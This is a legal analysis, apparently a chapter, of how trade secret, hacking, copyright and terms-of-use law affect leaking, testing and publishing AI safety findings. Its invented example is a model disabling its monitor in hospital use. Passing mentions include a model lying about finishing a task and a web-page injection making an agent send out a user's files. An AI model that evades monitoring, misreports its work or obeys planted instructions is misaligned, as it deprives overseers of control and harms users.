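Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), almost any business, financial or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have "independent economic value" because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

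The company in the example easily meets the condition about secrecy measures. The law requires reasonable precautions, and a leak by one of 60 authorised readers does not make them unreasonable.

Economic value is harder to show. Until 2016 the federal definition depended on whether the public knew the information. Congress then changed it to depend on whether the information is known to another person who can obtain economic value from disclosing or using it, which in practice usually means a competitor. The company therefore has to explain what a competitor would gain from the report.

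Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law whose test is very similar to the federal one. New York relies on court decisions instead. The federal act leaves state law in place, so a company can sue under both. In California, a company suing under state law must identify its secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side, so it cannot simply claim an entire document.

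Reverse engineering and independent discovery are proper means of learning a trade secret, so a researcher who tests a released model and sees it switch off its monitor has not misappropriated anything. If such tests are easy to run, the company may also lose its trade secret claim to the result, because a rival could readily ascertain it. The failures most likely to remain trade secrets are therefore those of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

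### Whether a safety failure can be a trade secret

A company can argue that knowledge of a failure is valuable in itself. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, negative information can qualify as a trade secret, such as the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A rival that read a red-team report could learn to avoid a certain training method without paying for the experiments.

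This argument applies better to the test method than to the result. A rival's engineers would learn very little from the bare fact that a model disabled its monitor in 31 of 200 trials. The company would lose sales if customers knew, but that harm comes from what customers learn about the product and doesn't depend on a competitor using the information.

The company could reply that the definition does not mention competitors. Customers who avoid a faulty product gain economically from knowing about the fault, as do investors who sell the company's shares in time. A rival could also quote the figure in its advertising. But on that reading, almost any bad news about a product would be a trade secret, and the law would give companies a right to hide defects. A court would probably resist that result, though the statute's wording does not rule it out. There is little case law on AI failures.

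The strength of the claim therefore varies within a single report.

| Part of the invented report | What a rival could do with it | Likely strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Copy it or avoid it | Strong |
| Design of the monitoring software | Copy it | Strong |
| Prompts and test procedure | Save the cost of devising its own tests | Moderate; weaker if outsiders could easily devise them |
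| The result, 31 failures in 200 trials | Advertise against the company | Weak |
| The executives' decision to release | Advertise against the company | Very weak |

A newspaper that prints the result and the decision but leaves out the method avoids most of the trade secret risk it would take on by posting the full report as proof.

### What the company can claim against the engineer

Under federal law, misappropriation includes disclosing a trade secret without consent when the person learned it "under circumstances giving rise to a duty to maintain the secrecy" of it. The engineer learned the secret through their job and had a duty under the NDA to keep it confidential. Liability does not depend on whether the engineer was authorized to open the file or sent it out of concern for patients.

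The company could recover its actual loss and any gain the engineer made. If neither is easy to measure, a court can instead award a reasonable royalty, the price a willing buyer might have paid to use the secret. If the engineer acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can also award up to twice that amount in extra damages, plus the company's legal fees. The engineer's lawyers would argue that a wish to warn people is not malice, and that the company can claim only for harm caused by rivals using the secret, not for customers who left because the model was unsafe. The company has three years to sue from when it discovers the leak or should have discovered it.

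If the company learned of the plan in time, it could ask for an injunction against the engineer. In extreme cases, a judge can also order federal officers to seize property without first hearing the other side. The chapter's text on the website of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, limits such seizures to cases where an ordinary injunction would not work and the target would probably hide or destroy the material. The target must also have used improper means or conspired to use them, and the court must normally hold a hearing within seven days. Seizing an engineer's laptop could meet those conditions, but seizing material from a newspaper that merely received an email would be unlikely to.

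Prosecution is less likely. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, but the government must prove that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. It must also prove that the defendant knew or intended that the owner would be harmed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. The engineer knows that the story will hurt the company but does not intend anyone to profit from the training method, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the newspaper's sales were the intended benefit.

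Sending the report to a broadcaster controlled by a foreign government would be riskier. Anyone who takes a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls commits a separate offence, economic espionage. The benefit need not be economic, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

### What the company can claim against the newspaper

Under the statute's wording, the company has a good case against the newspaper too. A person misappropriates a secret by disclosing it with reason to know that it came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. The word "confidential" on every page gives the newspaper reason to know this. Merely acquiring a secret is also misappropriation if the recipient has reason to know that someone got it by improper means, which include breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing another person to breach one.

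Trade secret claims against recipients often fail because the plaintiff cannot show that they knowingly obtained or used the secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, which had hired some xAI engineers, because xAI had not plausibly alleged such knowledge, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A newspaper holding an internal report stamped confidential could not defend itself by claiming it didn't know.

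It would turn instead to *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania high school, an unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two leaders of the teachers' union. One of them said that if the school board would not move, they would have to go to members' homes and "blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio commentator, who played it on air. The union leaders sued for damages under wiretapping laws that forbade people to disclose a call if they had reason to know it had been recorded illegally.

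The Supreme Court accepted that the broadcast had violated those laws, but held six to three that the First Amendment protected it. According to the opinions on FindLaw, the Court relied on three facts: the defendants had played no part in the interception, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public issue. The majority thought the normal way to deter illegal recording was to punish the person who did it, and that it would be "quite remarkable" to silence a law-abiding person to deter someone else.

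In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court majority expressly left open whether the law could punish disclosures of trade secrets. Two of its six members, Justices Breyer and O'Connor, wrote separately that they read the holding narrowly, stressing that the speakers on the recorded call had threatened physical harm and had little legitimate claim to privacy. Breyer cited the Restatement of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American law, for the view that trade secret law permits disclosures relevant to public health or safety. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains no such rule, although a judge could still follow the Restatement when interpreting it.

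A newspaper with the red-team report could compare the danger to hospital patients with the threat in the phone call in *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. The wiretapping laws in that case did not forbid receiving a tape, so Vopper had broken no law until he broadcast it. Trade secret law does forbid some knowing acquisitions, so the company's best reply is that the newspaper never obtained the report lawfully. The newspaper would answer that a legislature cannot escape the First Amendment by making it illegal to receive news.

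The reporter's conduct also matters. If the engineer sent the report unasked, the newspaper's position is similar to that of Vopper, the radio host in *Bartnicki*. If the reporter told the engineer which files to copy, the company can argue that the reporter induced the breach and that *Bartnicki* does not apply. Much ordinary reporting falls between these cases, since reporters routinely ask sources whether they have documents. The courts have not drawn a clear line.

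The nearest decision on trade secrets favours publishers. After Russian intelligence officers hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, the committee sued WikiLeaks for publishing the stolen files, claiming that some of them contained trade secrets. John Koeltl, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed the suit in 2019. He held that WikiLeaks could publish the files because it had taken no part in the theft and they were of public concern. He reasoned that if WikiLeaks could be liable simply because the documents were called secret, any newspaper could be too. Other courts need not follow the decision. It also involved political documents, which receive the strongest protection, and an AI company would argue that a page of training settings deserves less.

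### Whether a judge would stop the story

The company would rather prevent publication than collect damages after it. In Michigan, Ford Motor Company tried to do so and lost.

Robert Lane, a student, ran a news website about Ford. Anonymous sources, probably current and former employees, left internal documents at his house or in his truck, or mailed them to him. In July 1999 he published material on quality problems with the Mustang Cobra's engine, and then on Ford's fuel economy and emissions plans. When Ford told him it would sue, he put about 40 more documents online, some of them highly sensitive. On 25 August a court temporarily barred him from using or disclosing any internal Ford document.

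Thirteen days later, in *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane*, federal trial judge Edmunds (1999) lifted that ban. Edmunds found substantial evidence that Lane had violated Michigan's trade secret law. Lane knew the documents were confidential and that at least some of his sources were breaching their duty to Ford. But an injunction would have been a prior restraint, and Ford's commercial interests could not justify one. Edmunds relied on the Pentagon Papers case and on an appeals court ruling that had let Business Week publish documents from a lawsuit despite a court's secrecy order.

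Edmunds let Lane publish both the engine and emissions documents, which in her view raised issues of public concern, and the later batch, which seemed mainly useful to Ford's competitors. The result did not depend on each document's value to the public. She also found it troubling that Lane might have used the threat of publication to extract concessions from Ford.

The ruling left Ford with other remedies. Edmunds noted that Michigan's law allowed money damages, that a prosecution might be possible and that a court could have stopped someone bound by a contract or a similar duty from publishing. Lane, who had agreed to most of Ford's other demands, was still barred from infringing Ford's copyrights or soliciting its employees for secrets. Ford dropped its appeal in January 2000, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ford abandons appeal in Internet publication of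 company documents* (2000). The decision stands, but no higher court has reviewed it and it does not bind other judges.

California's highest court has been more willing to allow injunctions. In 1999 Andrew Bunner posted DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVD encryption, on his website. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption system, said that the program contained its trade secrets and that someone had obtained them by breaking a licence agreement. A trial court ordered Bunner to remove the program. A state appeals court reversed the order as a prior restraint, but the California Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003).

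In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction against publishing trade secrets was content neutral, because it protected property regardless of the information's message, and that it was not a prior restraint. The court also held that the technical details of the DVD industry's encryption were not a matter of public concern. Justice Moreno described the holding as narrow. In his reading, the First Amendment does not categorically forbid such injunctions, but appeals courts must review them independently instead of deferring to the trial judge.

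The Supreme Court had also only assumed that the association had a valid trade secret claim, and sent the case back for the lower court to check. In 2004 the California Court of Appeal examined the evidence and overturned the injunction again. It found that so many people had already posted the program that it was probably no longer secret, and that the association had not shown that Bunner's own posting would cause it further harm. LexPlug's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* summarises the rule that widespread publication on the internet may destroy a trade secret.

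In the invented case, a judge who followed Edmunds would let the newspaper print the whole report. A California judge who followed *Bunner* might allow only part of it. An injunction covering the result would be hard to defend, because a model that switches off its monitor in a hospital is plainly a matter of public concern. The training method is more like the DVD encryption, so the judge might forbid the newspaper to print the pages describing it. If the report had already spread online, the company would probably get no injunction, though it could still seek damages from the engineer for destroying the secret.

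Even a publisher who wins may have to delay publication. The court issued its first order against Lane on the day Ford filed its complaint, and the order lasted almost two weeks. A delay of that length could allow an AI company to launch a model before the material is published.

### The search for the source

A company may care more about finding the leaker than about the newspaper. In November 2004 two Apple fan websites, PowerPage and AppleInsider, described an unreleased Apple device for connecting musical instruments to a computer. Apple sued the unknown leakers for misappropriating trade secrets, then demanded records from PowerPage's email provider to identify them. Jason O'Grady, who ran PowerPage, asked the courts to block the demand.

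In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked Apple from using civil subpoenas to identify who had leaked its alleged trade secrets to news websites. The court gave three reasons. Federal law on stored communications does not let an email provider hand over the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena. California's shield law, which protects reporters from contempt when they refuse to name sources, covers people who gather and publish news online. The websites' operators also had a constitutional privilege to protect their sources, and Apple had not exhausted other ways of finding the leakers.

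Apple argued that these protections did not cover the information because it was a trade secret. The court disagreed, reasoning that when trade secret law and the constitutional right to share information cannot both be satisfied, the statutory right must give way. This is one of the strongest statements on the subject by an American appeals court. But Apple had not sued the website operators, so the court did not decide whether they were liable for what they published.

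The protection also depends on the court, because Congress has not passed a shield law for federal courts and state laws vary. Edmunds ordered Lane to file a sworn statement naming or describing the source of each Ford document. Lane testified that he did not know who his sources were, so the order revealed little.

Shield laws help the engineer in the example less than they help the newspaper. Because only 60 people could open the report, the company can look for the source in its own access logs and outgoing email without asking the newspaper. Companies that depend on trade secrets have good reason to pursue insiders. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law protects their technology poorly.

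### Disclosures that federal law protects

The engineer could have given the same report to a government official without liability under trade secret law. When Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, it added an immunity, section 1833(b), which appears with the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. It protects an individual from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law in two situations:

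- the person discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, and does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law;
- the person includes the secret in a complaint or other document that they file under seal in a lawsuit or similar proceeding.

Someone who sues an employer for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal and reveal it only under a court order.

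The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it would protect many invited testers. Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that covers confidential information, or the contract must refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that omits the notice cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees from that employee, but it can still sue for ordinary damages.

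The list does not include the press, so the engineer who emails the newspaper has no immunity, even if the report proves a crime and officials have ignored an earlier warning. It does not include foreign officials either, so a report to the EU's AI regulators would fall outside the wording. The section also does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The engineer needs to suspect a violation, such as a false statement to hospital customers about the monitoring software.

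The section's immunity also covers only trade secret claims, so a company could still sue the engineer for breach of an NDA, and the engineer would have to argue that public policy bars the claim. The section does not excuse unlawful access, such as using a colleague's password to reach the report.

Whistleblower immunity may not end a trade secret lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a manager who had carried boxes of company files out of its office. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer to report illegal conduct. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit, because Loftus had yet to prove what he took, whether his lawyer had all of it and whether he had used any of it for another purpose. The judge also ordered him to return the files. An engineer who relies on the immunity is therefore safer giving the report to a lawyer at once and using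 it for nothing else.

### The wider exception in EU law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines secrets and misappropriation in much the same way as American law, and it also covers third parties who ought to have known that someone disclosed a secret unlawfully. Unlike the American statutes, it builds free expression into the trade secret claim. Article 5 requires national courts to dismiss a company's application if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret:

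- in exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that the defendant acted to protect the general public interest;
- as a worker telling workers' representatives what they needed to know to do their job;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

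The newspaper in the example would rely on the clause on expression, and the engineer on the clause on wrongdoing. The wrongdoing clause is broader than the American immunity because it covers misconduct that is not illegal and does not require the engineer to go to an official. If the company knew of the fault and sold the model to hospitals without telling them, a court could well call that misconduct. If the model turned out to be dangerous but nobody had behaved badly, the engineer would have to use another clause.

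Article 5 does not give publishers complete immunity. To decide whether a defendant was properly exercising freedom of expression, a judge has to weigh the value of the story against the company's interest. The directive also leaves much to national law. Under Germany's version, a disclosure of wrongdoing need only be suited to protecting the public interest, whereas the directive requires the person to act for that purpose. The United Kingdom, which implemented the directive before leaving the EU, did not copy Article 5 and relies on the public-interest defence in its existing law of confidence. Article 5 also applies only to the directive's own remedies, so it does not by itself prevent the company from dismissing the engineer.

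### xAI's challenge to compelled publication

Companies also use trade secrecy to resist laws that require them to publish information themselves. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. It covers systems released since January 2022.

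On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that its choice of data is valuable because competitors do not know it, so forcing it to publish that choice would take its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. The day after suing, xAI published a brief summary of its training data that it said revealed no secrets. Hattingh, in a commentary on the case, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also published summaries.

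The Supreme Court has recognised some takings claims over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a pesticide maker's data after promising to keep it confidential, but it found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A developer that releases a new model today knows what AB 2013 requires, so its claim is weaker than it would be for models from 2022 and 2023, before California adopted the law in September 2024. xAI could also cite a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes.

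Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. The company had not alleged that it used data its rivals lacked or cleaned its data in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction. He thought the summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Courts protect commercial speech less strongly.

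xAI faced a common difficulty in trade secret cases, where a company has to describe its secret to a court in enough detail to prove that it has one. Courts can accept such details under seal. xAI may still supply them, because the order decided only whether the law would apply while the case continues.

xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The court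 had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries.

AB 2013 does not require anyone to publish incident logs or test results. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees xAI's complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments that could be made against other AI transparency laws. A company could say that a safety framework or an incident summary reveals how it trains and monitors its models, much as xAI says that a list of data sources reveals how it built Grok. If the Ninth Circuit requires proof of a specific secret before blocking a disclosure law, that argument will be harder to make about the fact that a failure occurred than about the method behind it.

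## Computer access, copyright and terms of use in outside testing

A researcher who has signed no NDA and holds no leaked file can still break the law in how they test a system. Trade secret law lets anyone study a released product, but computer-access law, copyright law and the developer's terms of use govern how testers may access it.

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. The assessors' only agreement with the developer is usually the terms that every user accepts.

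### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The simplest offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the defendant acted for financial gain or to further another crime. The computer's owner can also sue, generally if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion.

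Publication is not an element of the offence of unauthorised computer access. Someone who breaks into a developer's server is liable even if they never tell anyone. Publishing one's own conversation with a public chatbot is not itself unauthorised access.

For years the main legal risk to researchers under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was its ban on exceeding authorised access. Several federal appeals courts applied the ban to people who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden, so ignoring a website's terms might have been a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that his department allowed him to use only for police work. The Court held six to three that he had not violated the act, because a person exceeds authorised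 access only by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Under this test, which the majority called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, Van Buren's motive made no difference because he was entitled to access the database.

An account holder who asks a chatbot questions that its terms forbid is in much the same position as Van Buren. A tester who finds a way to read other customers' conversations, or to reach a model that the company has not released, has accessed parts of the system that are off limits.

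In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A developer could therefore argue that its terms put some kinds of testing off limits. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the leading American developers are based, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the act, but that continuing after the owner has individually withdrawn permission can. Facebook had sent a letter telling Power Ventures, a company that collected users' data with their consent, to stop. By the same logic, a researcher who opens a new account after a developer has banned the old one takes a much greater legal risk than one who only broke the terms.

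It is harder to classify a model's refusal to answer as an access barrier. Someone who gets a model to write what its developer trained it to refuse has obtained newly generated text, not a file the company had locked away. That looks more like a breach of the terms of use than unauthorized access. The company would have a better argument for unauthorized access if the text contained its confidential instructions or another customer's data.

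According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, lawmakers and legal experts disagree over whether the same statute can make companies liable when their AI agents break into outside systems. One obstacle is that the act requires intentional access, which makes it easier to apply to a researcher who deliberately enters a server than to a company whose agent did so without instructions.

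States have their own computer crime laws, and some are broader. The same appeals court has read California's law to cover a person who logs in with a valid password and then knowingly takes data without permission.

### Federal prosecutors' policy on security research

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people engaged in good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The department also told prosecutors not to treat a breach of an ordinary website's terms of service as a crime in itself.

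The policy is guidance to federal prosecutors. It can be revised without Congress's approval, and defendants have no right to rely on it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from bringing civil claims.

The policy also covers only part of the testing that people do on AI. If a chatbot exposes other users' messages, that is a security flaw. But a recruitment model's bias against equally qualified women is not one, because the model discriminates without anyone breaking into anything. It is equally hard to call a model insecure because it lies to its user about having finished a task or encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm. The policy uses the word "safety" to describe how the researcher should use the results, but the access itself must still be aimed at a security flaw.

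Some failures involve both a security flaw and a flaw in the model's behaviour. For example, a hidden message on a web page could make an AI agent send out its user's files.

For tests of bias, a court decision offers more reassurance than the policy does. Researchers planned to create fictitious profiles on recruitment websites to find out whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited such profiles, so the researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking the terms in this way would not violate the act. The ruling is not binding elsewhere, but it fits well with *Van Buren*, decided a year later.

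### Digital locks under section 1201

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, generally prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a device to examine its software may violate the section even without making an unlawful copy.

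The copyright owner can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its loss. Wilful circumvention for commercial advantage or private gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence. The law also bans distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, so a researcher who posts working code alongside a paper takes an extra risk. Judges may issue injunctions, but the law expressly forbids them to impose a prior restraint on speech that the First Amendment protects.

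Congress included several permanent exemptions in Section 1201 and, because it expected them to become outdated, created a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, whether the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses of particular kinds of work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures*, 2024).

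One temporary exemption already covers good-faith security research on software. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs, or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. This helps someone who takes apart a talking toy they bought, but it does little for an uninvited tester of ChatGPT or Claude, because those models run on computers whose operators have not agreed to the test.

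### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the last round of rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases, and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters then argued for a wider category of "trustworthiness" research, including research on biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported. In effect, they wanted protection for tests that the security exemption does not cover.

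The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, and a group of academics told the Copyright Office that unclear protection was likely to deter research. They cited an open letter on the subject signed by many researchers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the office must consult, also supported the research. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not produced enough evidence, including evidence that the research would not infringe copyright.

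In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, and the Librarian of Congress accepted her advice that October. Perlmutter agreed that the research was important. Her main reason for refusing was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. The final rule, quoted in Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, said that "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns". Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency was better placed to act. The office called the section "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", according to Ritti's *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (2024).

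The refusal still helped researchers somewhat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the office clarified, at the Hacking Policy Council's request, that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A tester accused of circumvention for typing prompts into a public chatbot can now cite that clarification, though courts need not follow it. It would not help a tester who also broke encryption or used someone else's password.

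Perlmutter's reasoning also shows that copyright law can do little for a researcher whose account the company has closed, because an exemption removes liability for bypassing access controls but does not require anyone to restore the researcher's access.

The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next round ends. In the last round, the Copyright Office took petitions in the summer of 2023 and written comments over the following winter, then held hearings in the spring. On the same timetable, petitions for the next round would have closed in the summer of 2026, and written comments would fall in the winter of 2026–27. Supporters of an AI exemption would have to show what they failed to show in 2024, that section 1201 stops the research rather than the companies' terms of use.

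### What developers' terms of use forbid

Everyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of use. Companies revise these often. The table compares rules that four developers published in 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Rule on getting past safeguards | Room for outside research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden | Testing that OpenAI supports, and research that follows its publication policy |
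| Anthropic | Forbidden where the aim is harmful output | With Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| Google | Forbidden, including hostile prompts meant to make a model misbehave | Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes; possible exceptions for educational or scientific work |
| xAI | Forbidden | Members of an official red team, or others with xAI's approval |

OpenAI's rule was the most generous to uninvited testers, because it exempted a category of research without requiring them to ask first. In its publication policy, OpenAI also welcomed papers on weaknesses and bias in its models. Google had an exception for scientific work, but Google decided whether to grant it. At Anthropic and xAI, researchers who wanted to be sure of staying within the rules had to get permission, which a company can refuse to a critic.

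None of the four banned publishing the results. A user who asks ordinary questions and publishes the answers, however embarrassing, stays within all these rules. Problems arise when a tester tries to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent, but such tests are often the most informative, because people who mean harm will not stick to ordinary questions.

Some researchers can avoid the ban if a company invites them to test its models. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered selected participants up to $15,000 for finding general methods of defeating the company's safeguards, and asked everyone else to report safety problems under its disclosure policy. As with OpenAI's biology bounty, though, testers who accept such an invitation may lose the freedom to publish.

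### Account suspension and claims for breach

The usual penalty for breaking the terms is loss of the account. All four developers reserve the right to suspend users or end their access, and they don't need a judge's approval. Suspension partway through a study can be worse than a lawsuit, because the researcher can no longer repeat the tests, even if a reader doubts the results. Google's users can lose more than most, because its terms let it close an entire Google account, including email and files, for serious or repeated breaches.

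The film artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account after he began posting his results, then banned two more that he opened to continue. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still published the images in January 2024. Under the *Power Ventures* decision, opening the extra accounts was probably the most legally dangerous thing Southen did.

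A developer can also accuse a tester of wrongdoing in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI made the accusation as a defence and did not sue over the prompts, but such an accusation might worry a university researcher with no legal department more than it worries a newspaper.

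A developer that sued a tester for breach of its terms would have difficulty recovering revenue lost because of the published results. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published reports that hateful posts were spreading on X, Elon Musk's social network. X sued, alleging among other things that the group had collected posts in breach of X's terms, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case under a state law against lawsuits that punish speech. He concluded that X wanted compensation for the reports' effect on advertisers. A company that seeks such damages has to meet the First Amendment's requirements for a defamation claim, and X had not alleged that the reports were false. X appealed. If other judges take the same approach, a developer could recover the costs of the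 testing itself, such as the expense of extra load on its servers, but not the revenue from customers it lost when people read the results.

Researchers avoid most of these difficulties when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can run the model on their own machines, where there is no account to suspend and no server to enter without permission. The licence may still restrict what they do, and the weights of the most capable American models are not available.

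### How long courts have stopped publication

Two disputes over ordinary security research show what can happen when a company learns of a paper before it appears.

In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were due to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's public transport system. Two days before the talk, the transit authority sued them and MIT, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next day a federal judge, Douglas Woodlock, ordered the students not to provide information that would materially help anyone defeat the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

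The order did little to keep the material secret. The conference had already handed out the slides, and the authority had attached a confidential report by the students to its own court papers, which anyone could read. Ten days after the order, when the conference was over, another judge, George O'Toole, let it lapse. He thought the authority was unlikely to win, because the part of the act it relied on concerns sending harmful code to a computer, and the students had planned to speak to an audience.

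An English court imposed a much longer delay. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands had found weaknesses in a cipher used in car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer about nine months before they planned to present their paper at a conference in Washington in August 2013. Volkswagen, whose cars used the system, applied to the High Court in London for an injunction.

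Volkswagen's claim concerned the source of the cipher, which the researchers had worked out from a program sold on the internet. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss found that Volkswagen would probably show at trial that someone had built the program with confidential information, and that the researchers had reason to suspect this. He recognised the high value of academic speech but thought that the security of millions of cars outweighed it. The researchers refused to publish without the cipher's details, saying that other scientists would then be unable to check their work. The paper appeared in August 2015, after a settlement under which the researchers removed one sentence.

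English judges can stop publication before a trial if the claimant is likely to win and the harm from publishing outweighs the public interest in it, while American judges start from a strong presumption against any such order. That probably explains much of the difference between ten days and two years. The material mattered too, because the Garcia paper was about the cipher itself. Most AI test results describe how a model behaves, and a researcher can usually leave out the exact inputs without making the finding meaningless. But even a short delay can weaken AI findings, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time an order expires, and can then dismiss them as out of date.

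### Cathedral and Anthropic

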